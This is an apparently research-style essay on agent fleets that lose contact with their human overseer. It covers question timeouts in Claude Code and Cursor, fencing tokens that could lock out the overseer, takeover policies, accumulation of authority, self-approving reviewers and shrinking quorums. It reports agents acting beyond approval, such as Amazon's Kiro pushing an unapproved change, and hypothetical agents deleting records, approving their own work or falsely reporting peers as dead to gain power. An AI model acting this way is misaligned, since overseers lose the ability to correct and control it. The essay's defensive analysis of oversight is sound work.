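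The timer is still available, with settings of 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and never. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that the option selected in the dialog when time runs out becomes the answer. A user who moves to a risky option to look at it and then takes a phone call could therefore choose it by accident.

Turning the timer off may not always be enough. *askUserQuestionTimeout が効かない／効きすぎるときの見分け方* (claudehowto, 2026), a Japanese troubleshooting guide, describes a case in which Claude Code continued without the user's answer after 200 seconds, although the setting was "never". The undocumented variable on that user's computer was set to 200 seconds. According to nocode.tech, this variable overrides the ordinary setting, so it is the likely cause, though claudehowto doesn't consider this proven. Anthropic has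 since closed a related route, by which a program running Claude Code could set an undocumented time limit on a question when it answered a permission request.

Sixty seconds would be a short timeout even for an AI agent, and a person who has to look something up before answering can easily need longer.

### Timeouts that looked like decisions

When the user didn't answer a question, Claude Code sent the model an accurate message that nobody had responded, while the coding tool Cursor sometimes sent a false one that the user had decided to skip the question.

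*AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026) is a bug report by a Cursor user. Devin Baillie had the agent ask eight sets of questions and submitted no answers. Each time, the agent received a message that began "Questions skipped by the user" between 18 minutes and more than three hours later. In an earlier overnight session, the message arrived after about 44 seconds. In at least one case, it reached the agent while Baillie was typing an answer, which was then lost.

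Cursor's staff traced this to dropped connections. When the connection between the user's computer and Cursor's servers had been idle too long, it closed. The software then filled in an empty answer to the open question and reported it as a skip. So when the network cut the agent off from its overseer, the agent received what looked like an instruction from the overseer.

The message was identical to the one for a real skip, so the model could not have told the two apart, however carefully it reasoned. The person may not have noticed either. Another user's computer went to sleep with a questionnaire open, and when it woke up, the questionnaire was still on screen but the agent had already changed the files.

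In a second thread, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member said that reporting a timeout as a skip was the best default for most users. One user there had received up to ten questions at once and lost the answers they had already written when time ran out. They asked for an adjustable time limit and a separate message for timeouts. In June, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* added a request that a late answer either reach the model or produce a warning that it hadn't.

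From version 3.10, Cursor keeps the question open when the connection drops, and the agent goes on waiting. This fix removes the known cause, but the company didn't add a separate message for timeouts, which would also have protected users against causes that nobody has found yet.

Mercer explains in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* that questions from OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also include a time limit, after which the program showing the question may close it on its own. Mercer's first remedy is to instruct Codex to leave the limit out. That makes sense only if the model sets the limit itself, which would mean the agent can decide how long its overseer has to object.

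### The case for not waiting

Thariq made the change because users had complained that questions were blocking long jobs. Alders agreed that this was a real problem. He had sometimes left a project to run for hours and returned to find that Claude had asked a question near the start and done nothing since.

If an agent asks its overseer a question five minutes into an eight-hour night and waits until morning for the answer, it loses almost the whole night. Suppose its best guess has an 80% chance of being right, and a wrong guess would only waste the night's work. Then guessing will probably produce finished work by morning, while waiting will produce none. It would be silly to wait if the question were which of two layouts to use for a web page.

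Waiting also gets harder as fleets grow. If H oversees 20 agents that each ask three questions an hour, H receives one question a minute. If each answer takes two minutes, H can answer only half of them, and the backlog grows by 30 every hour. H would probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and gives it as a reason for asking less. Its auto mode uses classifiers, models that sort actions by risk, to decide which actions can go ahead without the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the standard setting for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

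*The Human Gate That Kept Every Agent Idle for Hours* describes how GenBrain AI, which develops a platform for agent fleets, left its own fleet idle for hours. A program reminded idle agents to check for new tasks, but to avoid interrupting a conversation, it sent no reminders for 15 minutes after anyone opened an agent's terminal. The founder opened a terminal about every ten minutes, which restarted the 15 minutes each time. The agents received no reminders even though they had work waiting, and the founder kept checking on them because they seemed stuck.

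Two other bugs made this worse. The gate also held back urgent reminders, and a misnamed variable stopped some messages from arriving. GenBrain AI cut the 15 minutes to two and let urgent reminders through. The case shows that a system can wrongly conclude that an overseer is present, as well as that one is absent. It doesn't show that agents should act without approval, because the human hadn't withheld any.

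### The case for waiting

Guessing is reasonable in the example of the night's work only because a wrong guess would waste nothing more than time. If B guesses that H would approve the deletion and goes ahead, a 20% chance of being wrong means a 20% chance of losing customer records.

Thariq wrote that he hadn't built AskUserQuestion as a safety gate, though he recognised that some users had come to treat it as one. One commenter in the same discussion defended the timer because a question is not a permission prompt and users can correct a bad choice later. Another pointed out that the tool mixes requests for authorisation, missing facts and preferences, which shouldn't share one time limit.

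If the overseer prefers one button colour and the agent picks another, the overseer can change it in the morning. If the agent doesn't know which database is live, a guess could be disastrous. If the agent needs authorisation, it can't substitute its own prediction of the overseer's answer, however confident it is.

The sorting is hard because the model does it before it knows the consequences. "Which database should I use?" is a matter of preference in a new project, but in an old one the answer can decide whether a migration destroys live data. People can avoid part of this problem by giving instructions in advance. Before going to bed, H could tell the fleet to choose freely among designs but leave every deletion until morning. The agents would then have H's actual permission to choose a design.

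A complete defence against bad guesses has to be outside the model. Another commenter in the discussion with Thariq warned against relying on Claude to ask before it does something disastrous. If B has no permission to delete the old records, it can't delete them even if it misinterprets H's silence.

### Fencing in reverse

Term numbers and fencing tokens protect a database by blocking writes from a replaced primary. Applied to an overseer, the same mechanism would block the overseer's instructions after an agent took over, when it should preserve the overseer's control.

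Suppose the fleet treats "overseer" as a role like any other, and H holds it in term 7.

1. H doesn't answer for 15 minutes, and the agents' failure detectors suspect H.
2. A majority of the agents votes to make A overseer in term 8.
3. The workers record 8 as the highest term.
4. H comes back from lunch, sees B deleting records and types "stop". The order carries the number 7.
5. The workers reject it as outdated.

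Every component has worked as designed. The fleet has exactly one recognised overseer, so there is no split-brain. But until step 3, the workers would still have obeyed a "stop" from H. From then on, the fence makes them reject H's orders, and nobody entitled to correct the agents can do so. Locking H's account, the nearest equivalent to forcibly shutting down a suspected machine, would have the same effect.

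A quorum doesn't help, because all the voters are agents under H's supervision. Even perfect agreement among them doesn't give them the right to replace H.

Sometimes a company does need to shut out an overseer, for instance because H has left or a thief has H's password. Somebody with authority over H should then do it and name a successor who can correct the agents. If K replaces H this way, the fleet can reject H's old credentials without losing oversight.

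The fleet could also accept "stop" from H or K at any time, even with credentials the agents believe are out of date, but require a current credential for permission to do anything new. If the agents are wrong about who is in charge, the fleet then stops too often. Someone with an old stolen password could also halt the company's billing, so the fleet should reject even stop orders from credentials the company itself has revoked.

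Leases are safe if the agents' permissions lapse unless H renews them, because the agents then lose power when H is silent. If H's authority lapses instead, the agents gain power from the silence. Metere's supercomputer system uses the safe arrangement and pauses agents whose leases have run out, although a group of coordinators grants the leases there, not a person.

### Stop, continue within limits, or take over

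An agent whose overseer doesn't answer can stop, continue with whatever the overseer has already approved, or take over the decision.

| What is true of H | Stop | Continue within limits | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| At lunch | The fleet loses an hour | Other work goes on and the deletion waits | B deletes the records, and H may disagree |
| Still thinking | B waits for the answer | B waits and does other work | H's answer comes too late |
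| Refusing by silence | H's refusal holds | H's refusal holds | B overrides H |
| Cut off, and wants all work to stop | All work stops | Approved work goes on until a limit is reached | Work goes on without any limit |
| Gone for good | The fleet stands still until the company replaces H | Work continues, then stops at the limit | Work goes on with nobody to correct it |

El Bruno (2026), in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, illustrates the principle that "Silence is not consent" with a simple example of stopping, written with Microsoft's software for building agents. A user asks an agent to buy ten shares in a simulated trade. Before the purchase, the program pauses and asks for approval up to five times, waiting five seconds each time. "Yes" approves the trade and "no" refuses it at once. If the answer is missing or unclear, the program tries again, and after the fifth attempt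 it refuses the trade. Any refusal holds for the rest of the request, so the model can't keep asking until it gets a yes.

The five-second limit is for a live demonstration, and El Bruno recommends choosing limits that suit the risk. A short limit does much less harm here than it did in Claude Code. If the user is only slow to answer, the agent doesn't buy the shares, and the user can ask again. Ordinary code outside the model determines how a missing answer is treated, so the model's tendency to push on and finish the task has no influence on it.

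Stopping can do damage too. If B halts halfway through moving the records, half may be in a format the billing software can't read. B should finish the current step or return to the last consistent state, save its work and then wait. The fleet's designers have to identify safe stopping points in advance.

The best rule for a fleet is usually to let agents continue within limits. B could hold off on the deletion, test the new records, prepare the commands for H to check, and work on tasks that don't depend on H's answer. The limits have to cover time and money as well as the kinds of action. Otherwise, B could still be testing records a month after H has died. If H answers late, the answer also has to reach B, unlike the answers that Cursor's software discarded.

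Under this rule, B may still misjudge what H has already approved. For example, B could take "Finish the migration" to include deleting the old records. B can't ask H, so it would be interpreting its own permission with the same stake in the result as before. Software that blocks deletions without a separate approval would prevent this mistake.

### When a pilot stops responding

Taking over makes the most sense when stopping is impossible. If a captain falls unconscious during a landing, the first officer can't pause the aircraft until the captain wakes up.

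Airlines teach a two-challenge rule, under which a pilot who gets no proper response to two spoken challenges assumes the other pilot is incapacitated and takes control. In *Study of simulated airline pilot incapacitation* (1971), Harper, Kidera and Cullen had captains in a flight simulator pretend to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach in poor weather. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer didn't take over.

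The study is good evidence that deference to a silent superior can kill. It doesn't show how often the rule makes a first officer take over from a healthy captain, because all the captains were pretending to be ill. It is also more than fifty years old, and airlines have since trained crews to speak up.

The two-challenge rule works under conditions that an agent fleet usually lacks. The pilots sit side by side, so a challenge can't get lost on a network. A captain who is busy can say so in two seconds. The first officer is licensed to fly the aircraft and will be in the same crash if the judgement is wrong. B can't see the person it is making a decision about, the channel between them may be broken, and B won't suffer the consequences of deleted records.

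Automation can also take over from both pilots. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there and lands by itself. Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, landed at an airport near Denver. An automated voice announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated.

The two pilots, who were the only people on board, were not incapacitated, according to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin lost pressure, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They decided to leave it on and watch it because they were surrounded by ice, cloud and mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They were ready to take over if it made a mistake.

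The automated announcement was wrong, but the takeover still ended well. Acting early was reasonable because pilots without oxygen can lose consciousness within minutes. The error did no harm because the pilots could turn Autoland off with a button, and its only task was to land the aircraft, after which it had nothing left to control.

An agent fleet may sometimes need something similar. If H is unreachable and B's program is destroying records, another agent should be able to halt B without asking. Halting B is a very small takeover with an obvious end, and H can reverse it. Deleting the old records because H is at lunch has none of these features.

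### What developers ask of their models

The documents Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how their models should behave do not treat a missing overseer as a reason to take charge.

Anthropic recognises in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that waiting for people can take a lot of time on long tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits for a human to answer a question, and to make its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running, it may wind the work down in an orderly way or try to get someone's attention.

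The constitution also covers compromised authority, for example when somebody has stolen the model. If Claude has strong evidence of this, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. This rules out a takeover even when the suspicion is correct. That makes sense, because a rule that let Claude take over when its overseers had failed would also lead it to take over when it wrongly believed they had.

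The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model working autonomously to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the goals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause. The scope must also include a "shutdown timer", a lease under which the model stops at a set deadline or condition unless the user approves an extension. The user's silence therefore eventually ends the model's permission to act, whereas with Claude Code's 60-second timer it gave the model more freedom.

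Both documents set out what a company wants from its models, but a model may not always comply, and the documents do not bind the software around it. Six months after Anthropic published the constitution, its own tool was instructing Claude to proceed without an answer. The instruction did not distinguish layout choices from choices with permanent effects, so a model that followed the constitution perfectly would have had to make that distinction itself.

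### Who can say yes in a team of agents

When a person doesn't answer, another agent may answer for them. Anthropic rules this out in Claude Code's agent teams, where a teammate can't approve a permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf. Claude Code labels each message between agents as coming from another Claude session, so the receiving agent doesn't mistake it for a message from the user. If the user has denied a teammate's request, the teammate can't get around the refusal by passing the request to another teammate.

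In auto mode, a classifier also checks messages before Claude Code delivers them, and treats any claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. Under a similar principle in the constitution, if an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody gave approval. In the billing fleet, if A tells B "H said it's fine", B should look for H's approval before deleting anything.

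These rules leave permission prompts to humans, but plan approval in the same teams is automatic. A user can have a teammate plan a complex or risky task before changing anything. The teammate can read files but not edit them until its plan is ready, then asks the lead agent for approval. Claude Code approves the request in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it.

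Nobody has judged an overseer absent here, and the planning stage may still improve the work. The teammate's later edits and commands also have to pass the usual permission checks. But a teammate normally starts with the lead's permission settings, so if the user has switched off permission prompts for the lead, the teammate has none either. The teammate can then carry out its plan without anyone else having read it, even though the plan is recorded as approved.

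## How authority accumulates through takeovers

When A takes over from S as orchestrator, A gets S's permission to merge changes into the live billing software. If nobody withdraws that permission later, A keeps it along with the permissions it already had. After several takeovers like this, one agent might be able to do most of what the whole fleet can do.

Authority accumulates accidentally when takeovers expand what an agent may do, though nobody intended to give it more power. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing et al., 2026) provides a way to measure this. For each outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project, the method looks for the smallest groups of people and agents that can bring it about. An agent's authority grows if it can do something it couldn't do before, or if it needs fewer others to take part.

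### Power-seeking, split-brain and ordinary promotions

An agent can accumulate authority without pursuing power, whether as an end or as a means, if permissions change hands when other agents time out. It could end up running the billing fleet just because it always answered its messages sooner than the other agents did.

The logs might look the same whether an agent took over to finish the work or to gain power, since a power-seeking agent could also report its peers as dead. One possible test is to ask the agent to give back the extra permissions. An agent that only wanted to finish the work should have no reason to resist.

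Authority accumulates when one agent comes to hold several roles. This differs from a split-brain, in which one role has two holders, and either can occur without the other. For example, S might really crash and A might fill in for an hour. If H then starts a new orchestrator but forgets to withdraw A's permission to merge, A's authority has grown without a split-brain or a false suspicion.

Permissions also grow through ordinary decisions by someone entitled to make them, as when H gives B access to a second database because B's job now requires it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility along with the task. In a takeover, a timer may trigger the same transfer without anyone having to consider which permissions should go with the work.

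*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" for an agent's accumulation of more access over a series of tool calls than any single task needs. A takeover could be one step in such a series, but capability creep can also happen when no other agent has gone silent.

### Three takeovers in the billing fleet

In one case, agent A goes silent while writing a new invoice template, and agent B finishes it using permissions B already had. B has more work but no more authority, so this doesn't count as accumulation, even if A was still running and the fleet ends up with two templates.

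In some fleets, B wouldn't need anything from A because all the agents start with the same permissions. Chen and colleagues found that the helpers Codex launches inherit the main assistant's permissions, so each can do as much alone as the main assistant can, which they call authority replication. Takeovers matter less in these fleets, but only because every agent already has broad authority.

**B inherits A's credentials.** Suppose agent A may issue $1,000 in refunds this month and has issued $700 when agent B wrongly concludes that A has crashed. If B gets a fresh copy of A's permission, B can issue $1,000 and A can still issue its remaining $300. Together they could pay out $2,000, twice what the company allowed.

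Combining two agents' permissions can also allow actions that neither agent could take alone. If A could read customers' bank details and B could send files to outside companies, B can send bank details to an outside company once it takes over A's permissions.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies both problems in agents that are replaced by new versions of themselves. A central record gives the successor only what its predecessor hasn't spent, and blocks the predecessor in the same step. B would get $300, and A could issue no more refunds. The system also allows an action only if a single grant covers all of it, so B couldn't combine A's right to read with its own right to send. The design passed all 16 tests in which the software crashed partway through a change. However, it protects only actions that pass through its checks, and B would still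 end up with A's permissions as well as its own.

An Amazon outage in December 2025 shows what an AI agent can do with borrowed permissions, although it involved no takeover. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but that it had the permissions of the engineer it was working with and pushed a change without approval. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, called the outage user error, "not AI", and said it had affected one service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, so the two accounts differ mainly about who was to blame. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

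**A fills in for R and approves its own work.** Before the takeover, A's changes went live only after R approved them and S merged them. Once A acts as reviewer, S is the only other agent needed. If A later takes over from S too, A can change the live software alone.

This is the clearest case of accumulation, though the approval may look like a formality. Chen and colleagues' scale gives an agent a score of 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one other participant and ⅓ if it needs two. A's score for changing the live software rises from ⅓ to ½ and then to 1.

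They measured a similar effect in Codex by examining 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords. In the modes with approval, Codex could bring about 597 of them, but the assistant needed the user or a reviewing model for 279 of those. In the mode without approval, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone. Removing the reviewer added only two outcomes to what the system could do, but it raised the share the assistant could bring about alone from 53% to 100%. The user chooses these modes, so this isn't a takeover, but a worker that replaces its reviewer would have the same effect.

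A is also likely to be a poor judge of its own changes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as monitors on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation. Telling a model that an action came from the same model did not alone have this effect. If R is unavailable, a fresh copy of A should therefore be a better substitute than A itself, though it may still miss the same kinds of errors.

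### The argument that authority will concentrate

False suspicions keep occurring, and some of them lead to takeovers. The successor often gets the old holder's permissions, and successors probably give permissions back less often than they receive them. Agents can also take over from reviewers and monitors, which can remove the checks that would otherwise catch the problem. If all this is true, authority will tend to collect in fewer and fewer agents, even if no agent seeks it.

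There are good objections to each of these steps.

#### Wrong takeovers may be rare

Methods such as Lifeguard prevent most false alarms, and a fleet can also require H's consent before any takeover. With these precautions, a fleet that runs for one afternoon will probably have no mistaken takeovers.

For a fleet that runs for months, rarity only slows accumulation. If nobody returns the permissions, each error adds to those before it.

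#### Permissions can belong to tasks

A fleet could give agents permissions that end with a task, so that a successor has nothing left over to keep. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor for coding agents that works this way. In one example, the agent has to add a time limit to two files:

1. At the start, the agent has access to the first file and its tests.
2. When it needs the second file, it requests access, and the monitor checks the request against rules that somebody wrote in advance.
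3. The monitor grants access, and the agent edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and the monitor withdraws access to the second file.
5. If the agent tries to use the old permission again, the monitor refuses.

Santos-Grueiro compared the monitor with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks. After the permissions should have ended, the monitor blocked all ten attempts to reuse them, while the other system allowed all ten. The tests were small and controlled, and the monitor works only if every tool call passes through it. But the results suggest that withdrawing permissions needn't make agents less useful.

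Another approach is to keep passwords away from the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and makes requests on the agents' behalf. If A never had the password for the refund service, B can't inherit it when it takes over A's work. The survey also covers credentials with their limits written into them.

Few fleets are likely to have such protections yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that early proposals agree on tying permissions to a task and narrowing them each time an agent passes work on, but describes this agreement as an intuition shared by a few sources. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires that authority not accumulate as agents delegate to one another, and finds that no widely deployed system completely solves the problem.

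Restrictions on an agent can also be much weaker than its role suggests. Chen and colleagues found that a helper in the coding agent OpenCode, meant only for exploring code, could bring about all 537 outcomes that the main agent could, because both could run commands on the computer. A comparable helper in Google's Gemini CLI could only read files.

Tying permissions to tasks works best when a task has a clear end, such as a passed test. An orchestrator needs permission to merge for as long as it holds that role. When an agent takes over a role like this, the permission ends only when somebody decides that the takeover is over.

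#### The old holder can get the role back

Hand-back means returning a role to its original holder once that holder proves to be alive. If this happened automatically after every false suspicion, wrong takeovers would do little lasting harm.

Hand-back is probably less common than takeover, for several reasons. A missed heartbeat triggers a takeover, but nothing triggers a hand-back unless somebody has programmed it. The fleet may have killed the original holder to prevent a split-brain. Once the work is running smoothly again, nobody has an urgent reason to change anything. After GitHub's 43-second network break in 2018, hand-back took until the next morning, partly because the new primaries had already accepted users' data.

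Automatic hand-back can also make things worse. In September 2012, GitHub's primary role moved back and forth between two slow servers. The same could happen in an agent fleet whose orchestrator is healthy only half the time. The fleet can avoid this by waiting to hand the role back until S has been stable for, say, an hour. Or it can leave A as orchestrator and withdraw the permissions of A's old role, so that A doesn't hold both sets.

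*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that withdrawing permissions is also hard. Suppose A, while acting as orchestrator, schedules a deletion for midnight and creates a separate password for a helper agent. When S returns, the fleet cancels A's task, ends A's program and withdraws A's password, but the deletion is still in the queue and the helper's password still works.

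Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the authority at its source and having every service that could carry out an old request refuse it. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew authority at its source. The runs with both measures stopped it. If a service doesn't supply enough evidence, their system reports the outcome as unknown and never changes that to success just because time has passed.

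Checking permissions only at the start of a task would also let A finish whatever it had begun. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that changes to permissions interrupt agents mid-task.

A fleet must also avoid removing too many permissions. Agent A might have permission to read the customer records both as acting orchestrator and for its own work. When S returns, A should lose only the permission it had as acting orchestrator. The record therefore has to include why an agent has each permission, which a plain list of passwords can't show.

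So automatic hand-back is possible, but it requires more than a message that S is alive. Where designers haven't built it, temporary permissions will probably last longer than intended.

#### Reviewer roles can be reserved

A fleet could forbid workers to take over a reviewer's role. If R went silent, changes would wait until R returned or H appointed another reviewer. The system in Zhu and Wang's paper on replacing agents also requires independent evidence before a new version of an agent takes over. Certifiers with different names don't count as independent if the same party controls them all.

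GitHub has a rule of this kind for its AI assistant Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so somebody else has to approve it.

But AI can now also review code. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Days later, GitHub announced that Copilot's approval could count toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If they enable it for a repository where Copilot also writes code, one company's software may be both worker and reviewer.

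That need not involve the same agent or any takeover, and a separate conversation should avoid the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. But *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, a 2025 study, found that coding agents and review bots often came from the same provider. According to the study, this could reinforce the provider's biases.

Reserving roles also creates pressure to get around the restriction. In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user's automation for approving low-risk changes couldn't approve changes written by other Cursor automations. The user asked whether the writer and the reviewer could have different identities, and considered creating a second one by hand. The request is understandable for small documentation fixes, but a second identity would satisfy the rule without making the review more independent.

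Reserving the reviewer role can therefore prevent A from approving its own work, provided the software enforces the restriction and somebody checks that the reviewer is separate from A. However, work stops if R stops. A human overseer's role needs the same protection, for the reasons given in the discussion of absent overseers.

#### What people have observed

People have observed most steps in this argument separately. Gas Town's watchers killed healthy agents. Codex and Claude Code give new agents the permissions of the agent that started them. At Amazon, borrowed permissions reportedly bypassed a second approval. Evidence that permissions persist comes from controlled tests, and evidence of slow hand-back comes from a few database outages. Nobody appears to have counted how often AI agents return the permissions they gain in a takeover.

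No published incident appears to show one agent gaining lasting authority through a series of wrong takeovers. The claim that authority tends to concentrate is therefore a prediction based on how these parts would work together. Gas Town, the best-documented fleet, is only partial evidence for it because a killed worker was usually replaced with a new session in the same role, so no surviving agent gained the killed worker's permissions.

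### Twelve roles over ninety days

A simple model shows how much depends on hand-back. Suppose a fleet has 12 agents with one role each, and each role has a 1% chance per day of a wrong takeover. That rate is invented but not extreme. In the earlier illustration of timeouts, each agent was falsely suspected about once every 20 hours, so only about one in 120 of those suspicions would have to lead to a takeover to reach 1% per day.

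If successors never return a role, the chance that it is still with its original holder after 90 days is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. On average, 7.1 of the 12 roles are then in the wrong hands. If the fleet immediately reverses a share *h* of wrong takeovers and never reverses the rest, the average number of displaced roles is

12 × [1 − (1 − 0.01(1 − *h*))⁹⁰].

| Wrong takeovers reversed at once | Displaced roles after 90 days | Displaced roles after a year |
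|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Half | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Nine in ten | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Reversing nine in ten works well for 90 days, but the remaining errors add up, so a regular reset works better in the long run. If H restored all 12 roles every Monday, an average of only 0.8 would be displaced by the end of each week, however many years the fleet ran. Cursor's fleet, which starts fresh after each cycle, may get a similar benefit if the restart also resets the agents' permissions.

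The model treats takeovers as independent, although one network failure could cause several at once. It also weights all roles equally, although displacing a reviewer is usually worse than displacing a worker that formats invoices.

#### When the most responsive agent takes over

The number of displaced roles doesn't show who holds them. If successors were chosen at random, the 7.1 roles would be spread across the fleet, and the agent with the most roles would usually have two or three.

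Many designers would instead choose the agent that answers fastest, because it is probably alive and has time for more work. Suppose this is always the same agent, M, and that nobody ever falsely suspects M. Each of the other 11 roles then has a 60% chance of moving to M within 90 days. If no roles are handed back, M holds an average of 7.5 of the 12 roles by then, including its own. The average falls to 5.0 if half of the wrong takeovers are reversed immediately, and to 1.9 if nine in ten are.

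A fixed order of succession could have the same effect. If agent A is always next in line, it gains authority every time someone else is wrongly suspected of having failed.

M's extra work would eventually slow it down, which limits how much authority it can accumulate. But if the other agents then suspect that M has crashed, they may pass all of its roles together to the next agent, and the authority would remain concentrated.

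Choosing by speed could also favour agents with fewer checks. An agent that waits for R's approval before each step is silent for longer than one that skips approval. If the fleet gives more roles to agents that answer quickly, the agent that skips approval will tend to get more of them.

Starting a new agent is an easy alternative to a takeover, because it takes only seconds. Anthropic suggests starting a replacement to continue the work of a teammate that has stopped. If the replacement gets only the vacant role's permissions, no agent ends up with the permissions of two roles. This doesn't help if the silent agent is the only one allowed to start others, and the replacement lacks any information the old agent hadn't written down. For most workers, though, a replacement seems a better default than giving the role to a colleague.

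### A majority that shrinks

Authority can also concentrate within a group that votes. Suppose a majority of five AI supervisors must approve every deletion of customer records, and the group may vote to remove a member that has gone silent. All five are running, but the slower ones sometimes take a long time to answer.

1. With five members, a majority is three. One supervisor is slow, and the other four remove it.
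2. With four members, a majority is still three. Another is slow, and the remaining three remove it.
3. With three members, a majority is two. The two fastest supervisors remove the other one.
4. With two members, a majority is two. Neither can remove the other, but together they can approve any deletion.

The two remaining supervisors now make every decision, although the three they replaced are still running and might disagree. A majority approved each removal, and there is no split-brain if every supervisor keeps track of the current list. If a tie-breaker let one designated supervisor continue when the other went silent, a single agent would be left in charge.

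The process also removes the more careful members first. A supervisor that spends 20 minutes checking the backups before it votes is more likely to be mistaken for crashed than one that approves everything in two seconds.

If each of five supervisors has a 1% chance of being wrongly removed each day and removals are permanent, the chance that two or fewer remain after 90 days is about 67%. If the group immediately reinstates nine in ten of those wrongly removed, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

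A fixed requirement of three votes out of five prevents this. The group could still ignore silent supervisors, but a deletion would always need three votes. If three supervisors were silent, the other two would have to wait. The delay might be small. If each supervisor were unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, three or more would be unreachable at once for less than two minutes a day on average. A shared cause, such as an outage at the company that provides the model, could make the wait much longer.

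Corosync, software that coordinates groups of servers, offers both approaches. By default, it fixes the required number of votes at startup. According to the manual page for Corosync's *votequorum*, a group of eight servers needs five votes, so it keeps working after three failures and stops after a fourth.

The cluster software Corosync has an option called "last man standing". If an administrator turns it on and some servers disappear, Corosync waits ten seconds by default, then recalculates the majority from those that remain.

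| Servers remaining | Votes needed by default | Votes needed with "last man standing" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, so the group stops | 2 |
| 2 | 5, so the group stops | 2 |

Going from two servers to one requires a separate tie-breaker option, which by default favours the server with the lowest ID number.

The losses must come in stages, with time between them to recalculate how many votes are needed. A series of small failures can then leave two servers in control within a minute. If six of the eight servers disappeared at once, the remaining two would fall short of the five votes they needed, and the group would stop. The manual calls it essential to combine this option with another that makes a newly started group wait until all its members have been present at the same time.

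The shrinking majority is reasonable for servers that hold copies of the same data, because two healthy copies can do the job of eight. Supervisors are different, because a company that asks for three approvals wants three separate judgements. If a supervisor really has failed, H can appoint a replacement to keep the group at five.
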